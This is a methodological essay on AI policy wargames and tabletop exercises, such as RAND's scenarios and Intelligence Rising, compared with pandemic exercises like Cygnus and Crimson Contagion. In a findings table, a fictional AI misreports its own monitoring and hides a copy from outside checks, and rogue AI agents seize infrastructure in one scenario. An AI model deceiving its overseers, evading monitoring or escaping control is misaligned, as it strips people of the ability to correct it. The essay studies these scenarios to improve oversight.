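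Facilitators steer the game, often without meaning to. Those who run the AI Futures Project's game come from the group that wrote AI 2027, so they have a detailed view of what ought to happen next. A good record will show signs of steering, such as close rulings that mostly go one way and injects that weren't in the plan. Writing down the odds before each roll helps, as does having a second facilitator who expects AI to progress slowly and can object to a ruling on the spot.

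The timetable can also force a crisis. The AI Futures Project reports that most of its games end in superintelligence, which is unsurprising when the AI's abilities follow the AI 2027 forecast. Organizers can spot this problem in the record if the crisis arrives in the same round whatever the players did. They can correct it by replaying the game from the same start with slower progress and letting the players' choices change the pace. If the players stop the training, the AI should stop improving, or the facilitator should explain why it hasn't.

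Adler also points out that he is "not actually a superintelligence" and that his plans were probably worse than a real one's would be. A facilitator may make up for this by declaring that the AI's plans work, but the record then contains entries like "the AI persuades the general" with no account of how. Organisers should label these entries as their own assumptions. Giving the AI player advisers, extra time and access to the other players' notes makes the role somewhat stronger.

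But no remedy removes the problem, so an exercise is better at exposing a weak safeguard than at showing that a safeguard works. If an ordinary person playing the AI gets around a safeguard by a method that would work in reality, a cleverer system could presumably do the same, but it might also succeed where that person fails.

Using an AI to play the role doesn't solve this yet. For the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), researchers had an AI system play a hostile state against NATO defence attachés in an imaginary Arctic crisis. They tested whether it could credibly imitate a government's decisions at a basic level, which is much less demanding than playing something that outthinks governments.

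Finally, players may take risks that they would avoid in office, where they could lose their jobs or people could die. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a game about the Taiwan Strait in December 2024 in which the human team kept escalating and signalling that it was ready to confront China directly, while an AI team played defensively. Because the comparison was with a machine, it doesn't show that the humans were bolder than real officials would be. Comparing the same people's play with their conduct in office would be much more informative, but crises are rare and that evidence seems to be missing.

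A drastic move in the record that nobody questioned on legal or human grounds suggests recklessness, especially in the last round, when the player won't have to live with the result. To discourage such moves, the organisers can keep the end time secret and require the player to write a public statement to accompany the move. In the debrief, they can ask what would have stopped the player in real life. If the answer is a particular official or law, the next version of the game should include it.

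### A template for the findings

The table applies a short template to the invented round. The last column matters most, because a problem that doesn't affect any part of the policy's text isn't a finding about the policy.

| Problem | Who met it | At which move | Policy text affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could name a legal power to stop the training | President and chief of staff | Round 1, move 5 | Clause 1, "each government will stop its companies" |
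| The AI reported on servers that it was using itself | Head of the company, without noticing | Round 1, moves 6 and 7 | Clause 2, which doesn't say who or what may do the monitoring |
| China used the stolen model heavily until the signing | United States, without noticing | Round 1, move 4 | Clause 1, which covers training but not the use of existing models |
| The outside check missed the hidden copy | Safety player | Round 1, move 8 | None directly, since the dice decided it; Clause 2 requires no outside check |

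## What AI exercises have found about policy

Few published AI exercises gave players a draft policy to carry out, as the invented round did. Most put players in a crisis and recorded what they wanted but couldn't get. The findings are therefore mainly about what a government would lack, and researchers still have to work out which proposals depend on what is missing.

Rich Girven of RAND said in October 2025 that it had run 52 sessions of these exercises using nine scenarios, and that their aim was "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now puts the number in the hundreds. The three American after-action reports described below cover 20 sessions, a small part of the series.

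### A crisis without a known culprit

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour sessions that RAND ran over two months starting in spring 2025. The players played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials that advises the US president on security. In the first turn, they learned that a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and that 26 people had died in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible.

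The second turn took place a week later. The players now heard that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The agents didn't communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

The players' choice of response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to act before China could move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's immediate help to lock down networks. A government would struggle to mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so players in every session wanted a faster way to identify the attacker. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data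 centres that might be compromised.

All four groups tried to shut down the machines most at risk without shutting down everything, and doubted that the government could do it. Officials would need to know which machines were in use and get help from their manufacturers, some of which were foreign. Some players thought the off switches would have to be physical, since a compromised machine might not obey a command. The players also wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing set up before the crisis. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks that officials would use to coordinate the response.

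The missing plans included rules of engagement for fighting an AI and a way of deciding what to tell the public. In the two sessions that discussed the public's role, some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, but others objected that civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. The players also expected their emergency measures to harm the economy and society, but had no estimate of how much.

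Some of these findings come from the exercise's design. The organisers withheld the attacker's identity, so it isn't surprising that players wanted to know it. The organisers also set out to learn which capabilities and plans players wished they had, and the notetakers recorded wishes that the discussion only implied. An exercise run this way will almost always produce a list of missing capabilities and plans. The conflict between the three responses is more informative, because planners can learn from it which early moves would be hard to reverse if the first guess about the attacker were wrong.

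The players' backgrounds matter too. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four sessions, and in one session nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The players may be right that the US can't shut down selected machines, but someone would have to confirm that with the agencies and companies concerned.

Smith and colleagues call their report an initial view, and they changed the scenario slightly between sessions. They plan to run it again with some of the missing capabilities in place, such as a way to identify the attacker quickly. This would be a much better test of whether those capabilities matter. If players with the tool made the same decisions as players without it, the tool would matter less than the first four groups believed.

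### Two other American scenarios

RAND used the same format for a crisis over who would reach AGI first. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions. Players first received intelligence that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a performance threshold it said amounted to AGI, and asked for government support.

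The players had to judge both claims without a good way to check either. They wanted a framework for dealing with AI companies, and they often recommended investment and looser energy rules to help American developers. But the claim that made the company's request for help urgent came from the company itself, so a government that couldn't test the system would be relying on an interested party.

The recommendations also depended on what the players already believed. Players who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's, while those who worried more about the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. A different mix of players could therefore have produced different advice from the same scenario. The finding that the claims need to be checked depends less on who played, because both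 camps would have to know whether the company really had AGI.

The third scenario was about biology. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed by AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI had changed the biological threat fundamentally or only made it larger, and about whether to restrict AI models or go after the people who might misuse them.

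Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. A government can act on this without settling either disagreement, because early warning would also help against a natural pandemic. For the same reason, the finding is little help in deciding how to regulate AI.

### When the government has funded the developer

Exercises by RAND's European branch, reported in July 2026, came closer to testing a policy. The branch ran them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, senior officials played members of a cabinet.

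In the first turn, criminals were exploiting a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. A known company controlled the model and had received public money, so the cabinet could press the company for information or try to restrict access to the model.

The downloadable rival model in the second turn removed this advantage. It was open-weight, meaning that its parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) were public, so criminals could run copies that no company could monitor or withdraw. The first turn's policy had relied on criminals needing a model that a cooperative developer controlled. Ministers now had to fall back on measures such as protecting infrastructure, warning the organisations most at risk and working with allies.

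A rule that works through developers may work only until somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model. A government that adopts such a rule should probably use the time before then to strengthen its defences. The exercises don't show how long that would be, because the organisers chose when the competitor appeared.

The officials also had a conflict of interest. The state had publicly supported FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure of governance and damaging a strategic asset. Ministers could not assess the model independently and relied on risk assessments that the developer provided voluntarily and might have slanted.

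Participants suggested that public funding and procurement could give governments leverage to demand more information. But a government that funds a company also has a reason not to use that leverage, since what it learns could embarrass it. One remedy would be to make disclosure a condition of the funding from the start and let an agency that doesn't promote the company decide when to act. Organisers could test this by giving one cabinet such a contract and another none.

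Officials in these sessions also spent time arguing over whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary operational problem, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds in advance. They found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis. These complaints deserve more weight than the same ones from outside analysts, because senior officials are likely to know how their governments make such decisions. The funding conflict is weaker evidence, because the organisers wrote it into the scenario.

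### Companies, civil society and the Canadian exercise

Players in the Robot Insurgency sessions kept needing help from companies. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) examines what businesses and civil society could do without waiting for new laws. It draws on five RAND tabletop exercises, interviews and a literature review.

They propose that leading AI developers keep a separate team for AI risk and a formal route for raising concerns. A smaller company could start by listing its uses of AI, making a named executive responsible, and ensuring people can override the system in important decisions. Investors, insurers and large customers could ask for evidence of safety before doing business with a developer. Unions, employers and local organisations could prepare for job losses and give people reliable information.

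These actions are feasible under current law, which makes them attractive if a government is too slow, but companies may not take them. An insurer, which pays for accidents, may ask for good risk management, but a customer who wants the most capable model may not care. Cibralic and colleagues support a larger private role, but they base this on two other kinds of evidence as well as the exercises.

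The Canadian exercise behind *AI National Security Scenarios* involved a public body more directly. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, ran the full-day exercise in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Participants came from government, universities and business. The organisers call their findings preliminary and urge governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately. This recommendation calls for more preparation but doesn't favour any particular policy.

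### Intelligence Rising

Unlike RAND's players, who all advise one government, the players in Intelligence Rising compete, so they can deceive each other and break agreements. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play.

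Four teams, usually of two or three people each, represent the US government, the Chinese government, an American technology company such as Microsoft and a Chinese one such as Tencent. A turn works roughly as follows:

1. The teams negotiate.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to divide its research effort. It doesn't know what the others have chosen, and it can keep its own choices secret.
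3. The facilitator resolves all the choices together. Each team has a budget and scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military strength) and cyber power, which help decide whether its actions succeed.
4. Research moves the teams up a technology tree with four levels. New uses of AI also create "concerns", harms that players can try to reduce.

The highest level is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that reaches it rolls dice to determine whether its system is safe, and safety work during the game affects the result. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but everyone loses if several teams deploy such systems and one of them is unsafe.

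Companies almost always raced each other when their research was public. In most games, the two governments also competed by funding companies or buying from them, and in a large minority they competed directly. The side that was behind sometimes attacked to stop the leader. Military conflict never improved the outcome, partly because it destroyed safety research and gave everyone a reason to hurry.

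Governments usually responded to harms after they appeared. Some acted firmly on safety early in the game, then turned to other goals. Players rarely prioritized auditing AI companies, although American companies often acted without their government's knowledge.

Agreements between the US and China usually came late. Negotiations in the final turns mostly failed. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, at least one party usually broke it. Players had the best chance of a good ending when they recognised the problem early, built trust over several years and agreed on rigorous verification, though even then the result usually depended on a dice roll.

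The rules encourage several of these patterns, as the table shows. The right-hand column is an interpretation of the rules that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe.

| Reported pattern | How the design encourages it |
|---|---|
| Companies move faster than governments can regulate them | The designers intended this to happen unless governments act early |
| Teams race for the most advanced AI | Each team has its own victory conditions, and the game is implicitly zero-sum |
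| The US finds it harder than China to nationalise companies | The American team may have to pass extra checks that represent Congress or the courts |
| Parties break their agreements | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it wants to defect |
| The ending remains uncertain despite cooperation | Dice usually decide whether the most advanced AI is safe |

The designers may have built in these rules because they describe the world well, so the patterns may still be true. But a pattern that the designers built into the game can't confirm their view of the world when it appears in play.

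Choices that the rules left open are better evidence about the players. For example, the Chinese government and company teams often planned their turns together, although the organisers had presented them as separate. This might be how a Chinese company would behave, or only how people outside China imagine it would. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the UK, seven in the US and none in China; eight were fully remote.

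The players were also unusually interested in AI. At least 39 games included people who worked on AI or its governance, or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Expert players probably make more realistic moves, but they also start with similar ideas about what the danger is.

The findings come mostly from the facilitators' memories. They had filled in a form describing the main events for only 17 of the 43 games, and had written reports to clients for about a quarter. For the study, a colleague who hadn't facilitated any games gave each facilitator a document based on their own forms. Each facilitator then independently listed answers to three questions, including one about recurring storylines and behaviour. Finally, the facilitators met to group their answers and name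 the groups.

The facilitators listed their answers separately, which was a sensible precaution, but they had been sharing lessons for years, so their memories weren't independent. They also helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all of this. Nobody counted how often each pattern occurred from a full record of each game, so words such as "usually" and "most" are the facilitators' impressions, and dramatic betrayals are probably easier to remember than agreements that held.

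### Sorting the findings

The table sorts the findings by what would have to change. Missing authority means that nobody clearly has the power to act, or that officials don't know when they may use it. A wrong sequence means that a measure comes too late to work.

| Problem | RAND's American exercises | RAND's European exercises | Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing authority | No settled way to shut down privately owned machines or work with AI companies | No agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis | Legal and political resistance to nationalising American companies |
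| Missing tools | Fast identification of attackers; checks on claims about AGI; biological early warning | Independent evaluation of AI models | Verification strong enough to prevent cheating |
| Wrong sequence | A channel to Beijing has to exist before the crisis | Controls on one developer fail after an open-weight rival appears | Regulation follows harm, and negotiations start too late |
| Conflicting incentives | A company's own claim supports its request for help | The government has funded the developer it must restrain | Companies hide research, and parties break agreements |
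| Side effects | Shutdowns disrupt the economy and essential services | Restraining the developer damages a national asset | Attacking a rival destroys safety research and speeds up the race |

A new tool won't fix every entry. With an independent evaluation, the European cabinet would know how dangerous FlowGPT was, but ministers could still protect the company. If a policy depends on the government acting against its own investment, it needs both the evaluation and a decision-maker who is in a position to act on it.

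### What recurs, and why

Governments' dependence on AI companies for information came up in the Two Moonshots sessions and again in Europe. The Robot Insurgency players also lacked the expertise to analyse the AI, and many noted that most of that expertise is in the private sector. These exercises had different scenarios and mostly different kinds of players, so the problem isn't specific to one scenario.

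But these exercises share a format and many of the same designers. Joel Predd and Gregory Smith, for instance, co-wrote the Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots reports. RAND also tells players in this American series to assume that today's vulnerabilities will still exist in 12 to 18 months, so the government in the game is almost certain to be unprepared.

Intelligence Rising is a more independent check because other people designed it and its players compete under rules. It supports RAND's finding that some preparation has to happen before a crisis. RAND's players wanted a channel to China to be already in place, and in Intelligence Rising, agreements made in a hurry tended to fail. The AI Futures Project's pause story also supports the finding, because verification technology was missing. This is the best-supported of the recurring findings, and there is reason to believe it apart from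 the exercises, since officials need time to build equipment and learn whom they can trust.

Both also suggest that AI companies and governments will want different things. Their agreement is weaker evidence here because RAND wrote the company's request for help and the publicly funded developer into its scenarios, and Intelligence Rising put companies and governments on separate teams with their own ways to win.

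Other apparent agreement may come from assumptions the organisers share. In all of these exercises, AI soon becomes powerful enough to cause a national emergency or transform society, so they can't show whether preparing for that is a better use of money than dealing with slower harms. Donors to the RAND centre that ran the Robot Insurgency exercises include Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who also fund much other work on AI risk. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings, but their support could still affect which questions people study. An exercise designed by someone who expects slow progress, or by Chinese officials, would be a stronger check than another session in the same series.

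Nobody seems to have traced a change in law, spending or official procedure to any of these AI exercises. Most of the reports are less than a year old, and an official who played might have changed something without announcing it. It would also be hard to separate an exercise's influence from that of other advice. For example, if the United States set up a channel with China for AI emergencies, RAND's players would be only some of the people who had asked for one.

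There is better evidence that running the games changed the facilitators' views. In their preprint *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) write that they became much more worried about a race leading to war between the US and China. They also became more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially under an agreement that protected the autonomy of Western states.

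## Comparing exercise findings with later crises: the pandemic record

No AI emergency on the scale of RAND's scenarios has happened yet, so nobody can check the findings of those exercises against events. Pandemic planners can check theirs against Covid-19. British and American officials rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in 2016 and 2019, and recorded what went wrong before Covid-19 became a pandemic. Hindsight therefore can't have shaped their findings, although it can still affect which ones people remember.

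### Two rehearsals for influenza

The British rehearsal, Exercise Cygnus, ran for three days in October 2016. According to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), more than 950 people took part, mostly from where they would work in a real pandemic. They prepared for four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The exercise began in the seventh week of "swan flu", which up to half the population might catch. The vaccine had been ordered but hadn't arrived.

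Public Health England concluded that Britain's preparations were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local teams couldn't find out how many places there were, because private companies ran much of the sector. Ministers expected soldiers to fill in as drivers and prison officers, although soldiers would fall ill too. Local teams also worked from at least three sets of figures, all based on the same data.

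The organisers caused at least one of the problems. The Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments felt left out of decisions such as releasing a stockpiled drug because the organisers had dropped the usual meeting of the four health ministers for logistical reasons.

In August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion with 19 federal bodies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists in China caught a new bird flu and carried it around the world. The exercise began at a point 47 days after the first US case, and its scenario included a forecast of 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the US.

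HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) reports that HHS was supposed to lead the response but couldn't assign tasks to other departments or pay them for their help. Some officials thought HHS led the whole response, while others thought it led only the medical side and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) led the rest. States didn't know how to request supplies, and the country couldn't make enough masks, syringes or drugs.

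### Which findings 2020 confirmed

The table compares four of HHS's conclusions with what happened a few months later.

| HHS's conclusion | Events in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Officials disagree about who leads | HHS led at first, and FEMA took over coordination in March |
| The US can't make or import enough medical supplies | Hospitals ran short of masks and other protective equipment |
| Extra money from Congress can take two months or more | Congress approved $8.3 billion less than two weeks after the White House asked for funds |
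| A nationwide emergency declaration under disaster law is unlikely | President Trump declared one on 13 March |

The first two conclusions describe weaknesses that existed when the exercise took place, and the pandemic exposed both. The other two are predictions about what politicians would do, which HHS based on precedent. Both were wrong because Congress and the president acted unusually quickly in a real emergency. This supports Kokotajlo's point that officials are poor judges of what will become politically possible. An exercise can therefore correctly identify a missing capability without correctly predicting how a government will respond.

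In Britain, the clearest match was social care. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, reported that hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes between mid-March and mid-April 2020. Cygnus had shown that hospitals would rely on care homes in this way, but its lessons on social care were about finding enough places and staff. They didn't cover the danger that patients would bring the virus with them, which arose in 2020 because hospitals hadn't tested everyone they discharged.

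The match between exercise findings and the pandemic is weaker for protective equipment. Hallett (2024) notes in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that exercises had raised the subject repeatedly. The health department's most senior official told the inquiry that Britain never ran out nationally, but that some places had shortages and staff there used the wrong equipment. Britain had a stockpile, and part of the problem was getting it to people quickly.

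### Lessons that nobody finished acting on

The British government accepted all 22 detailed lessons from Cygnus. A minister told Parliament in October 2020 that it had acted on each of them, according to Parallel Parliament (2020), a website that republishes parliamentary records. But Hallett found a progress table from June 2020 in which 14 of the 22 were still incomplete. Both statements can be true if the government had started on every lesson but finished only eight. The finished work included a draft pandemic bill, which the government adapted into emergency legislation in 2020.

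The rest of the work stalled. A board set up in March 2017 to act on the lessons was supposed to finish by early 2018 but fell behind because it lacked staff. It then didn't meet for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him.

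The preparations for leaving the EU may have helped in other ways. Former ministers told the inquiry that the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, whom it could move to the pandemic response, and had built up stocks of critical medicines. The diversion also doesn't explain the whole delay, since the board had already missed its deadline.

A useful finding can be lost if nobody is assigned to act on it, as happened after a smaller exercise in February 2016. Exercise Alice was based on an imagined outbreak in England of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea, a plan to increase testing and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department was supposed to assign each action to someone but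 never did, and nobody completed the briefing paper. Failures like this are a practical reason to include an owner column in a dependency list.

Hallett concludes that the UK would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on the lessons of past exercises. That seems likely for testing and social care, but nobody can test it, and people who conduct an inquiry after the event can easily overestimate how obvious the right lessons were.

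The American delay is harder to blame on anyone, because HHS dated its final report on Crimson Contagion January 2020, the month in which doctors confirmed the first American case of Covid-19. HuffPost, relaying a *New York Times* investigation, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the exercise's lessons. After the final report, any government would have had too little time to build mask factories, though it could have settled who was in charge.

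### What Cygnus could not find

Cygnus did not reveal that Britain would need mass testing or a lockdown, partly because its designers assumed influenza. They first set the death rate at 2.5 percent of people who caught the disease, then lowered it to 1.5 percent because they expected antiviral drugs to help. In early 2020, Covid-19 had no proven drug treatment. Doctors in the exercise also gave stockpiled drugs to anyone with symptoms without waiting for a laboratory test, so players had little reason to ask how many tests the country could carry out.

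The starting date mattered as much as the disease. The exercise began in week seven, when the virus was everywhere and the players' job was to treat the sick and keep services running. In a 2020 statement, the minister acknowledged that Cygnus was not intended to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission. This matched the government's 2011 pandemic strategy, which Hallett criticises for treating the spread of the disease as inevitable. An exercise that tests whether people can carry out a plan will rarely show that the plan has the wrong aim.

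Crimson Contagion also assumed influenza, but its players had to deal with social distancing, remote working and school closures. They found that states closed schools at different times, which confused people, and that some organisations struggled to work remotely. Players can therefore find such problems even when an exercise assumes the wrong disease.

Britain also rehearsed for coronaviruses. Of the 14 exercises between 2003 and 2018 that Hallett lists, six assumed a coronavirus, as many as assumed influenza. The coronavirus exercises were about outbreaks much smaller than a pandemic, or about narrow questions such as how countries share laboratory samples. Alice, for example, ended with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts. These exercises covered testing and quarantine, but only the influenza exercises dealt with an outbreak on the scale of a pandemic. Hallett found that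 nobody in the health department or Public Health England considered Alice and Cygnus together and asked how to slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

At a meeting in February 2017 to discuss Cygnus, ministers did agree to consider whether non-essential workers should stay at home, and to study pandemics with other characteristics. Neither idea appeared in the board's work plan two months later. A good debrief can raise ideas that the exercise didn't test, but they are easy to lose because they aren't among the exercise's formal findings.

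### Dark Winter and the number ten

In June 2001, several American research groups ran Dark Winter, a two-day exercise about a smallpox attack. Former senior officials played the members of the National Security Council, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. In the scenario, terrorists infected about 3,000 people in three states, and the country had about 12 million doses of vaccine.

The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others. In the worst-case projection, the first 3,000 cases led to 30,000, then 300,000, then 3 million, with a million deaths. If each person infected three others instead, the same three rounds of transmission would lead to 81,000 cases, about 37 times fewer.

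Tara O'Toole, Michael Mair and Thomas Inglesby, who helped create the exercise, defended the figure in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002). They based it on past outbreaks that travellers had brought into Europe, and argued that few Americans were still immune. But Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a rate of three in a 2001 model, and found a historical average below two. Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, also in 2001, estimated that the rate had been between 3.5 and 6 in earlier populations with little immunity. Milton Leitenberg, a scholar of biological weapons, later criticised the exercise for assuming too high a rate.

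A rate of ten new infections per case was possible early in an outbreak, before doctors recognised the disease, but applying it to several generations of cases was pessimistic. This choice also affected the exercise's apparent findings. The players ran out of vaccine and struggled to decide who should get it, but both problems would have been much milder with slower transmission. The designers calculated the 3 million cases entirely from their own assumptions, so the figure is not a result of the exercise.

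Dark Winter's effect on policy is harder to establish. Its organisers briefed Congress in the summer of 2001, and the journalist Jane Mayer reports in *The Dark Side* (2008) that Vice President Dick Cheney watched a video of it soon after the September 11 attacks. The government then ordered enough vaccine for every American, and in December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate soldiers and health workers. Only about 40,000 civilians took part, although the early goal was roughly half a million.

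The government had already ordered 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine in 2000, before Dark Winter. The September 11 attacks, the anthrax letters that followed and fears about Iraq were also strong reasons to buy more. The record shows that Dark Winter reached powerful people at the right moment, but it doesn't show that they would have chosen differently without it.

### Do exercises improve performance?

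Reviews of research on health exercises find real benefits, but mostly immediate ones. In 2004, Edbert Hsu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of disaster training for hospital staff. Drills helped staff learn procedures and revealed problems with communication and patient flow, but the studies were too weak to support firm conclusions about effectiveness. A 2017 review by Elena Skryabina and colleagues, *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, found that participants generally reported better knowledge and more confidence, but it found much less evidence on how they performed in later emergencies.

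It is difficult to show that exercises improve the response to a later crisis, because emergencies are rare and organisations that run many exercises probably differ from others in money and leadership. South Korea expanded its laboratories and isolation facilities after its MERS outbreak and could test for Covid-19 at scale early in 2020, while Britain had only talked about such measures in Exercise Alice, a one-day discussion. Living through an outbreak probably does more to persuade a government to spend money than an exercise does, but the two countries also differed in many other ways that could explain why South Korea was better prepared to test.

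Britain has since tried to design a better exercise. Exercise Pegasus, which the government called the largest pandemic simulation in UK history, involved thousands of people in autumn 2025. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), the scenario was a new enterovirus, from a family of usually mild viruses, that spread from a fictional island. Separate days covered the disease's emergence, containment and mitigation, so players had to try to stop the virus, which was not part of Exercise Cygnus.

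Few of the findings from Pegasus are public. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaces the 2011 strategy, draws on early findings, and the government plans to publish the full report in winter 2026. According to National Health Executive, a trade magazine, the strategy includes better mass testing and contact tracing services and a draft bill that covers different kinds of disease. Covid-19 was reason enough for all of these measures, so they aren't evidence that Pegasus changed anything.

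Hallett recommended that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. The Pegasus report will come about a year after live play ended in November 2025. The government could reply that the exercise wasn't over, because in January 2026 it still planned to hold a final phase on recovery that summer.

### The exercises nobody remembers

In May 2015, Public Health England ran Exercise Valverde, in which a new coronavirus appeared in a fictional South American country and caused an international emergency. The exercise was about how countries send each other laboratory samples, and its main finding was that the process was complicated. The scenario's resemblance to Covid-19 is weak evidence of foresight, because planners imagine many diseases and one of them will usually resemble the next outbreak.

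After a disaster, journalists and inquiries pick out the exercises that resemble it. Hallett chose the exercises on her list for their relevance to pandemic preparedness, which was reasonable because her task was to explain what went wrong. Exercises about disasters that never happened, or that missed the main problem of one that did, get much less attention, so the well-known successes can't show how often exercises succeed.

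The same applies to the findings of a single exercise. A fair score for Cygnus would count all 22 lessons, including those on prisons and on British citizens abroad, as well as the problems of 2020 that did not come up in the exercise. Findings that fit almost any crisis would earn little credit. After a 2003 exercise on SARS, more than 85 percent of the delegates who commented mentioned the need for effective communication, which was correct but would apply equally to a flood. Cygnus's finding that nobody could count the free places in social care was much more specific, so it deserves more credit for being confirmed.

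A researcher could reduce the bias by collecting every exercise a government ran in a given period, listing the findings, and having people who hadn't seen the list describe what went wrong in later emergencies. This would work best for frequent events such as floods and hospital emergencies. For pandemics, the researcher would still be comparing dozens of exercises with the same few outbreaks.

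## What counts of game outcomes can show

Thomas Kwa has played in two of the AI Futures Project's games. In one, similar to AI 2040: Plan A, the US government was much more worried about AI and much more competent than the players would expect in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the other, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both a catastrophe and American dominance in AI unacceptable. The other players behaved roughly as they expected the real actors to, and the AIs won easily.

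These results reflect the games' premises more than the real world. The organisers decided in advance which government would be wise, so the games are not evidence of how likely a wise government is. Dice rolls determined the AI's goals in these games, so the two AIs may have had different goals. The group has also played about ten games on Plan A's premise, and some ended badly.

Even the contrast between the two results is weak evidence. If the AIs won half of all games regardless of which government was careful, two games would still end differently half the time. The humans would win the American game and lose the Chinese one a quarter of the time.

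Kwa's explanation of the results is more useful than the score because researchers can check it against what is known about chips, trade and alliances. Kwa argues that China would probably lose a race, so it has reason to accept almost any deal if the US proposes a pause, while the US can refuse a Chinese proposal and keep its lead. In the game, China couldn't get Brazil to back its proposal because Brazil was afraid to oppose the US. Kokotajlo thinks a bolder China could have done better by pushing for a deal early, and he would like to play the game again. China also had little time, because the game started about nine months before superintelligence.

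### Four out of four

More games would help, but less than people tend to expect. RAND's social scientists played their Cold War game four times in the 1950s, and nobody used a nuclear weapon. If players avoid nuclear use with probability *p* in each game, and the games are independent, the chance of four such games in a row is *p*⁴, which is 2.5 percent when *p* is about 0.40. The exact 95 percent interval for *p* therefore runs from about 40 to 100 percent, so the four results are compatible with a game in which players use nuclear weapons more than half the time.

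If all ten games in a series ended the same way, the interval would start at 69 percent, and with 30 games it would start at 88 percent. But an interval like this covers only further games with the same rules and similar players. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* recounts that RAND's mathematicians gamed the same conflict under other rules, and their players were quick to launch nuclear weapons. An interval calculated from the social scientists' four games could not have predicted that result.

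The organisers' assumptions can also determine much of the count. Suppose the organisers set the probability that the AI player is misaligned at 0.7, and the AI wins 80 percent of the games in which it is misaligned and none of the others. It then wins 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent, of all games. If the organisers set the probability of misalignment at 0.3 instead, the AI wins 24 percent with the same play.

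A figure such as "the AI won 56 percent of our games" combines the organisers' guess about how likely misalignment is with what happened in play. It is better to report the games with a misaligned AI separately, so that readers can apply their own estimate of that likelihood, but this leaves fewer games to count. If the AI won eight out of ten, the 95 percent interval for its win rate would run from 44 to 97 percent. Those wins would also depend on how the facilitator ruled when the AI tried something no real AI has done.

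### Games that aren't independent

The intervals above assume that the games are independent. Games with the same facilitator, players or script have more similar outcomes than independent games would. For example, a facilitator who thinks AIs will be very persuasive will let them persuade people in every game.

Suppose four facilitators run five games each, and all 20 games end the same way. The standard correction for this kind of grouping in survey statistics is to divide the number of games by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of games per facilitator and *r* is the correlation between games with the same facilitator. The results below are approximate.

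| Correlation | Equivalent number of independent games | Lower end of the 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 83 percent |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 58 percent |
| 1 | 4 | 40 percent |

In the last row, all games run by the same facilitator end the same way, so 20 games provide only as much evidence as four independent ones. Intelligence Rising's 43 games had three facilitators, and RAND's AI exercises share designers and scenarios, so both series provide less evidence than the same number of independent games would.

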